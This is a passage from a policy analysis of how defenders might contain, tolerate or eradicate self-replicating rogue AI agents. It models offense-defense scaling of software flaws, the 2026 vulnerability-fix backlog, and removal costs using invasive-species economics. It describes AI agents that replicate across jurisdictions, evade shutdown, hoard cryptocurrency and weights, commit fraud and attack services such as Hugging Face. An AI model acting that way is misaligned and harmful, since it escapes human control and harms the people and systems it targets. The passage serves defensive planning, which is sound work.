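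*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or how far it has spread. For example, if banks held large transfers to new accounts for a day, a rogue population could lose much of its income from fraud even though its agents were no weaker or easier to find. Toner's suggestions include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used security software and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

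Faster progress makes the buffer harder to use. A three-month doubling time gives defenders a larger advantage than a four-month one, but they still have only four months to prepare for a bigger jump. Toner accepts that buffers could be too short, and suggests lengthening them by delaying some open releases and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

Toner limits the argument to people misusing AI and is less confident that adaptation would work against machines more capable than their makers. A rogue population that lags behind the frontier falls between those cases, because no person directs it but defenders have stronger systems. That advantage depends on the stronger systems staying under control, but one of the models whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unreleased research model at OpenAI.

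### When both sides invest more

Better AI lets attackers and defenders search for more software flaws, and the effect depends on how many they have already found. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this with a program that contains N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random, and a flaw is useless to attackers once defenders know about it. As long as neither side has found everything, the number that attackers can use is

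A × (1 − D/N)

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws attackers find | Usable flaws if defenders find as many | Usable flaws if defenders find twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 25 | 19 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 24 | 8 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Extra effort on both sides helps attackers while both have found few flaws, because they rarely find the same ones, but it helps defenders once they have found most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. A two-to-one lead for defenders halves the peak number of flaws attackers can use and brings the peak sooner. It doesn't keep the harm constant, because usable flaws still rise from 8 to 12.5 before they fall to zero.

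The later, safer phase arrives only if defenders can eventually cover every weak point. The model adds no new flaws over time, but real software changes constantly, so defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. They might do better by proving mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. In October 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team announced that it had used such proofs to check over 100 open-source libraries and found bugs that years of testing had missed.

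Defenders also benefit if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, which is more likely if they use similar tools. Some evidence suggests that searches overlap. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's public list of flaws rose from two to more than 1,650 in two months, though some may be repeats of Anthropic's own discoveries.

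Other kinds of attack may never reach the safer phase. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that missile defence probably doesn't. If interceptors stop 90% of missiles, one gets through when ten missiles face ten interceptors, and 100 get through when 1,000 face 1,000. Fraudulent messages may follow the same pattern, although Garfinkel and Dafoe leave scams for later work. If agents send ten times as many messages and banks screen ten times as many, ten times as many people see one unless the screening also becomes more accurate.

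### Finding flaws and fixing them in 2026

A software flaw remains useful to attackers until somebody fixes it, even if defenders have already found it. The largest test of the gap between finding and fixing flaws began in April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to its Mythos model to search their own software, and used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the main obstacle was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some of the volunteers who maintain open-source projects asked Anthropic to slow down.

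Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the open-source counts for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

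The backlog of unfixed flaws tripled even though the share of flaws fixed doubled. Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, and maintainers fixed about 100. Suppose defenders find 80 of a program's 100 flaws and attackers independently find 40. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers can use 8 flaws. If defenders fix only 12% of what they find, attackers can use about 36, and defenders lose most of the benefit of having the better model.

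That comparison is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and some were wrong. More than 3,200 went to maintainers without an outside check. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. But VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports and accepted only six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

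Other evidence suggests that progress was even slower. VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, 15 of them new since September. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the data "fishy", criticises Anthropic for not releasing the details, and rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Both Anthropic and VulnCheck have a commercial interest here, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities.

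Companies that repair their own software have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had helped it find in version 148. Business customers used another of Anthropic's models to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies may be approaching the phase in which further effort favours defenders, while many volunteer projects still appear to be in the earlier phase. But nobody knows how many flaws Firefox has left, and the tenfold jump suggests that earlier searches found only a small share of its flaws. It would be better evidence of safety if a stronger model searched the browser and found very few.

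The backlog has not yet led to a wave of attacks. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only 2 of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a Google finding that attackers had exploited about 0.2% of disclosed vulnerabilities, and argues that defenders have at least a temporary advantage. But human attackers need only a few reliable methods and have little reason to try the rest. Agents that could write new attacks with little effort, as the Toronto worm did for three published flaws, might exploit many more.

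AI could also speed up repairs. The same editorial says a tool Microsoft tested on Linux took about 22 minutes to check each suspected flaw, at a cost of $3.60. Until such tools work reliably, false reports add to the maintainers' work. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports, and that Google suspended its open-source rewards programme on 1 October after a surge of invalid submissions.

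### Defenders who receive the fix late

Even a quick fix protects only those who install it. In October 2026 the PHP Foundation announced two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Two security groups had found them with the help of AI. Sundararajan recounts in *Black October* that details of the attack leaked before a fix was ready, that volunteers did much of the work on it, and that the first fix left out older versions of PHP. Cloudflare's chief executive said that attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions. Defenders had found the flaws first, but because of the leak, many websites lost the time this should have given them.

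Slow installation reduces the lead in the same way that a shorter lag would. If an organisation takes w months to put in place the protection that the newest model makes possible, its advantage over the agents is

2^((L − w)/d)

The next table again uses a four-month lag.

| Delay | Advantage if capability doubles every 4 months | Advantage if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.5 |
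| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 months | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 12 months | 0.25 | 0.16 |

An organisation that takes a year to act faces agents four to six times as capable as the model behind its protection. Faster progress helps organisations that act within the lag and hurts those that don't. According to Times Leader, many organisations still normally take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws, which would leave them some advantage. But it also cites a study that found companies had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting. Schools, hospitals and water systems that take years would have no lead.

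Some devices never receive a fix because their manufacturer has stopped issuing updates or, as with the XCPE television boxes, has supplied the malware itself. Internet providers can still block or isolate these devices. Automatic updates would help with other devices, and Times Leader proposes that the US government require them in the software it buys.

Better models don't give defenders authority over machines in other countries. The Palisade researchers warn in The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* that copies spread across several countries would be extremely hard to shut down because they would fall under different jurisdictions. Agents that survive in a country that is slow to act can still attack targets in stricter countries.

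### Harms that depend on absolute capability

The main objection to the argument for stability is that some harms depend on what agents can do, regardless of whether defenders are more capable. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success does. If defenders keep a constant lead, the success rate might hold steady, but the damage per success can still grow, as it did in the earlier example when agents moved from petty fraud to intrusions.

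Even a low success rate is intolerable if a single success does enough damage. A bank can refund the victim of a petty fraud, but one successful attempt to start a pandemic could kill millions of people. If defenders stop 99.9% of attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds. If the agents make 10,000 attempts, defenders have to stop 99.99% of them just to keep that chance at 63%.

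Biological weapons are the usual example. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable AI might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei doubted that giving everyone access to powerful models would help defenders more than attackers. He worries that AI could let people quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defending against one would take years even in the best case. A lag of a few months would then be far too short. Anthropic competes with the developers of open models, though Amodei says he opposes banning such models and wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

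However, some cyberattacks depend on the agents' absolute capability, and biological attacks can depend on their capability relative to defenders. If a water company hasn't updated its software since 2024, agents only need to be capable enough to beat its old defences. An agent that designed a virus would still need somebody to make it, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders with better models than the agent has. Governments could also stockpile protective equipment before any agent was able to use such a design.

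It matters more whether the defence can be in place before the agents get the capability, and whether people can recover from a failure. Defences against fraud and many intrusions can meet both conditions, at least for organisations that update quickly, but defences against a pandemic may meet neither. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to later work, but protection against an unfamiliar virus is far from covering everyone, so biology appears to be in the phase where attackers benefit when both sides invest more. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments watch for capabilities that strongly favour attackers and prepare ways to restrict them before they spread.

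## What waiting does to the cost of acting later

Governments that tolerate a rogue population can still decide to remove it later. The value of that option depends on what the agents gain in the meantime and how difficult removal will be by then.

### Lasting and decaying gains

If defenders stopped a population from acquiring anything new for a year, the gains it still had afterwards would be lasting ones, and those it had lost would be decaying ones.

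| Gain | What takes it away | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model weights | Nothing, once many people and agents have copies | Lasting |
| Notes and software for spreading | Deletion of every copy | Lasting, though parts go out of date |
| Cryptocurrency reserves | Spending, seizure, or companies refusing the money | Lasting until spent or seized |
| Working exploits | Patches, where owners install them | Decaying |
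| Accounts with cloud and AI companies | Closure by the company | Decaying |
| Hijacked machines | Repair, replacement or disconnection | Decaying, but slowly for household devices |

When gains decay, their total levels off. If a population finds 100 working exploits a month and patches make a fifth of its stock useless each month, the stock settles at 500. If the agents then stopped finding new ones, about 34 would still work after a year.

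A lasting gain, such as a better open-weight model, can let agents sustain a larger stock of something that decays, such as exploits. With the better model, they might find 200 exploits a month, which would double their stock to 1,000. The stock would stay at that level until owners patched faster.

Weights and notes can also outlast the agents that used them. A copy on a forgotten server costs almost nothing to keep, and somebody could restart the population from it years later. Weeds present a similar problem. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* lists long-lived seeds among the most commonly cited obstacles to eradication, partly because they make eradication more expensive. California's agriculture department declares a weed eradicated only after three years in a row without finding a plant. Defenders might have to keep watching for much longer, because people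 and agents can copy a file indefinitely, while seeds eventually die.

### Comparing the two bills

Suppose suppression costs $100 million a year, and a campaign to remove the whole population would cost $3 billion now. To compare them, economists discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5%, a bill of $105 million due in a year counts as $100 million today. If the yearly cost grows at rate g and the first payment is due now, the total in today's money, or present value, is

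$100 million × (1 + q + q² + …), where q = (1 + g)/1.05

If the cost stays constant, this sum never exceeds $2.1 billion, so toleration is cheaper. The table shows what happens if the cost grows. Its last column assumes that removal has a 50% chance of failing and that a failure leaves the suppression bill unchanged. Removal is then worth attempting only if suppression would cost more than $6 billion.

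| Yearly growth in suppression cost | Present value of suppressing forever | Year the total passes $3 billion | Year it passes $6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.1 billion | never | never |
| 2% | $3.5 billion | 68th | never |
| 5% | no limit | 31st | 61st |
| 10% | no limit | 20th | 30th |
| 20% | no limit | 13th | 17th |
| 50% | no limit | 8th | 10th |

If removal is certain to work, the break-even growth rate is only 1.5% a year, provided the growth continues forever. Faster growth doesn't have to last long to break even. If the cost rose by 20% a year for three years and then stayed at about $173 million, suppression would cost $3.5 billion in total.

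The yearly cost must also include the harm the remaining agents do. A 1% chance each year of a $5 billion loss adds $50 million to the expected yearly cost. That alone would raise the constant-cost total from $2.1 billion to $3.15 billion and make removal the cheaper choice.

Whether waiting saves money depends heavily on how the price of removal changes, so the thirteenth year in the table is not a deadline for acting. If suppression costs grow by 20% a year and removal stays at $3 billion, waiting two years saves about $65 million. If the price of removal also rises by 20% a year, the same wait adds $1.1 billion. If better tools instead cut that price by 20% a year, waiting two years saves about $1 billion, and the cheapest time to act is after five years, at a total cost of $1.4 billion.

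### What removal has cost with invasive species

Between 1972 and 2000, California's agriculture department tried to eradicate 53 infestations of 18 weed species. Rejmánek and Pitcairn analysed the results in a chapter of *Turning the Tide* (2002), edited by Veitch and Clout.

| Area over which the weed had spread | Infestations eradicated | Average work when eradicated | Average work so far when unfinished |
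|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 of 15 | 63 hours | 174 hours |
| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 3 of 7 | 180 hours | 277 hours |
| 1.1 to 100 hectares | 5 of 14 | 1,496 hours | 1,577 hours |
| 101 to 1,000 hectares | 3 of 13 | 1,845 hours | 17,194 hours |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 of 4 | – | 42,751 hours |

At Rejmánek and Pitcairn's estimate of $96 an hour, a successful eradication in the smallest size group cost about $6,000 on average. Each infestation in the largest group had already cost about $4.1 million, and none had been eradicated. Some of those projects may have succeeded later. Crews also spent far fewer hours per hectare on large infestations, which may explain part of the difference.

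In each of the three successes that covered more than 100 hectares, crews had to treat less than one hectare because the plants were sparse. While a rogue population is small, it might resemble those cases, with few agents to remove but a very large area to search.

Large infestations can sometimes be cleared or greatly reduced. In Australia, a project covering 3,277 hectares cleared a weed called kochia from 98% of the properties where it was known to grow. This took about 15,500 hours of work over eight years. In North and South Carolina, a 45-year campaign against witchweed, a parasite of crops, reduced the weed's range from 20,000 square kilometres to 28, but it cost more than $250 million and was still unfinished.

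*Eradication of Australia's vertebrate pests* (2020) says that eradicating an animal pest requires removal to outpace population growth at every density, every animal able to breed to be at risk, and no new animals to arrive. Despite many attempts, nobody had by then eradicated a well-established introduced pest from a continent. Most successes with mammals have come on islands, where the sea keeps new arrivals out. The internet is more like a continent, since people could launch new agents from anywhere after defenders remove the old ones.

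### When eradication pays

Olson and Roy (2003), in *The Economics of Controlling a Biological Invasion*, worked out when a government that wants to minimise total costs should eradicate an invader. In the simplest case, it should compare the cost of removing one more unit now with the harm that the unit and its descendants would do. If a unit does $1,000 of harm a year and its descendants' numbers grow at rate g, that harm has a present value of

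$1,000 / (1 − (1 + g)/1.05)

The discounted total is $21,000 if the numbers stay constant and $52,500 if they grow by 3% a year. Once growth reaches the 5% discount rate, the total has no limit until scarcity slows the growth. Faster growth therefore strengthens the case for eradication. The same arithmetic applies if the numbers stay constant but each unit does 3% more harm every year, which is how a suppressed population of improving agents might behave.

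Removing part of an invasion now can also make removing the rest more expensive, because what remains is harder to find. Olson and Roy cite evidence that the last 1% to 10% of an invasion can cost as much to remove as all the rest. The cheapest policy can then be to repeatedly let a small population grow and cut it back. In other cases, eradication is worth the cost only while the invasion is small, so a government that waits can lose the option. Olson and Roy assume that an eradicated species never returns and that the harm done by a population of a given size doesn't change over time. For rogue agents, the case for eradication is weaker because new ones could be launched, but stronger because rising capability lets the same number do more harm.

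Disease control offers another argument for complete eradication. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, argues that it never makes economic sense to hold a disease just short of eradication when eradication is feasible, because slightly more effort for a few years would end both the infections and the need for vaccination. Barrett and Hoel (2007), in *Optimal disease eradication*, derive the same result mathematically, showing that the best programme either vaccinates relatively few people or eradicates the disease.

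Smallpox shows how large the gain can be. The international campaign cost about $100 million over a decade, on top of existing control efforts, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, Barrett puts the benefits at about 450 times the cost.

His argument is relevant to the earlier example in which agents became eight times as capable. Defenders there needed a monthly removal rate of 0.5925 to keep the danger constant, while any rate above 0.60 would have eliminated the population. If they could sustain 0.5925 for years, they would do better to exceed 0.60 until no agents were left.

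But much of the return on eradicating smallpox came from stopping vaccination. After removing a rogue population, defenders would still have to watch for new ones, because the weights would remain available. If this monitoring cost $50 million a year, it would add $1.05 billion to the cost of removal in the earlier comparison.

Whether eradication succeeds also depends on the place where conditions are worst. Barrett's paper reports that polio was expected to be gone by about 2005, but the wild virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan twenty years later. A campaign to remove rogue AIs could also come close to success and then continue for decades, which would cost far more than the single failed attempt in the table.

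Countries may not share the work willingly either. When one country controls a disease better, its neighbours import fewer cases and have less reason to pay for control. A shared goal of eradication can change that, because each country gains permanently if all succeed. Even so, the international smallpox campaign struggled to raise money, although the United States would have gained about 50 times its outlay by paying for the whole campaign alone.

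### When waiting is the better choice

The strongest reason to wait is that tools improve. By 2002, conservation workers were clearing Norway rats from islands more than 1,000 times as large as the first they cleared about 40 years earlier, according to Veitch and Clout. Similarly, automated software repair and better payment tracing could make rogue agents easier to remove. Acting before the tools are ready might leave behind the agents best at hiding.

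The threat may also never grow, in which case early removal wastes money. In the earlier comparison, a government that removes the population at once pays $3 billion whatever happens. It could instead wait a year to learn whether costs are growing. If they are flat, it keeps tolerating the population and pays $2.1 billion in total. If suppression and removal costs are both growing by 20% a year, it removes the population then and pays about $3.5 billion in total. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of growth is below 63%. If learning takes three years, the total when costs are growing rises to $4.8 billion, and the threshold falls to 33%.

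Economists who study when to control invasive species are cautious about waiting. *Economics of invasive species policy and management* (Epanchin-Niell, 2017) reviews work by Sims and Finnoff, among others, on policies that a government could later cancel while recovering part of their cost. For these policies, "wait and see" is hard to justify unless the species spreads slowly and predictably. If it spreads fast, the possible savings from immediate control outweigh the risk of spending money unnecessarily. Slowing an invasion can be worthwhile even without removing the species, because it gives people time to adapt and develop new methods.

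Waiting is the better choice if suppression costs and the harm per unit are nearly constant, and if removal is becoming cheaper or would probably fail today. Defenders must also be able to notice a change in time to act. The case for waiting fails if the agents could do catastrophic damage in the meantime.

### What a policy of toleration would have to watch

A government that tolerates a population has to keep checking whether those conditions still hold. It can't tell from the number of agents alone, and four other measures matter more.

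- **Growth rate.** When the number of agents is steady, new units simply match removals, so a count reveals little about how fast the population would grow if removal slipped. Researchers could test how many working copies an agent makes in a month when it has to find its own targets. They would need to repeat the test after each release of a small open-weight model, and again some months later, because notes and harnesses improve. Investigators would also have to separate newly launched agents from the descendants of existing ones.
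- **Capability per unit.** Investigators could record which base model each captured agent used, much as geneticists distinguished Alpha from other coronavirus lineages. Testing that model together with the agent's own software would show what the agent could do, even if it had so far committed only petty fraud.
- **Reserves.** Investigators should measure savings by the computing the money can buy, which rises as inference gets cheaper. Any estimate would be a minimum, since investigators won't know about every wallet.
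- **Removal effort.** The budget has to follow the other three measures, because removal must rise with the growth rate to keep numbers constant, and by more if each unit becomes more capable.

Delaying a small budget increase can make a much larger one necessary. Suppose each shutdown in the earlier fixed-quota example costs $2,000. Holding the population at 10,000 agents then costs $9 million a month, or $10.8 million once a better model raises the growth rate from 0.50 to 0.60. If the budget stays at $9 million, the population escapes, and because of hysteresis, raising the budget to $10.8 million later is not enough. Eliminating the population would then take over $30 million a month.

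Extra money for managing invasive species often arrives late. *Building a synthesis of economic costs of biological invasions in New Zealand* cites an estimate that worldwide spending on reactive management is 25 times spending on proactive management. Early spending is also hard to defend because its benefits may not show at first. *The value of looking ahead*, which models control of the mountain pine beetle in North America, found that planning ahead slowed the insect's spread more in the long term, but that managers might not see an immediate improvement.

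Governments could reduce this delay by agreeing in advance which test results would release more money and which would end toleration. They would have to set the threshold for ending toleration low enough that removal was still feasible when the agents reached it, and pay for some spare capacity before it was needed.
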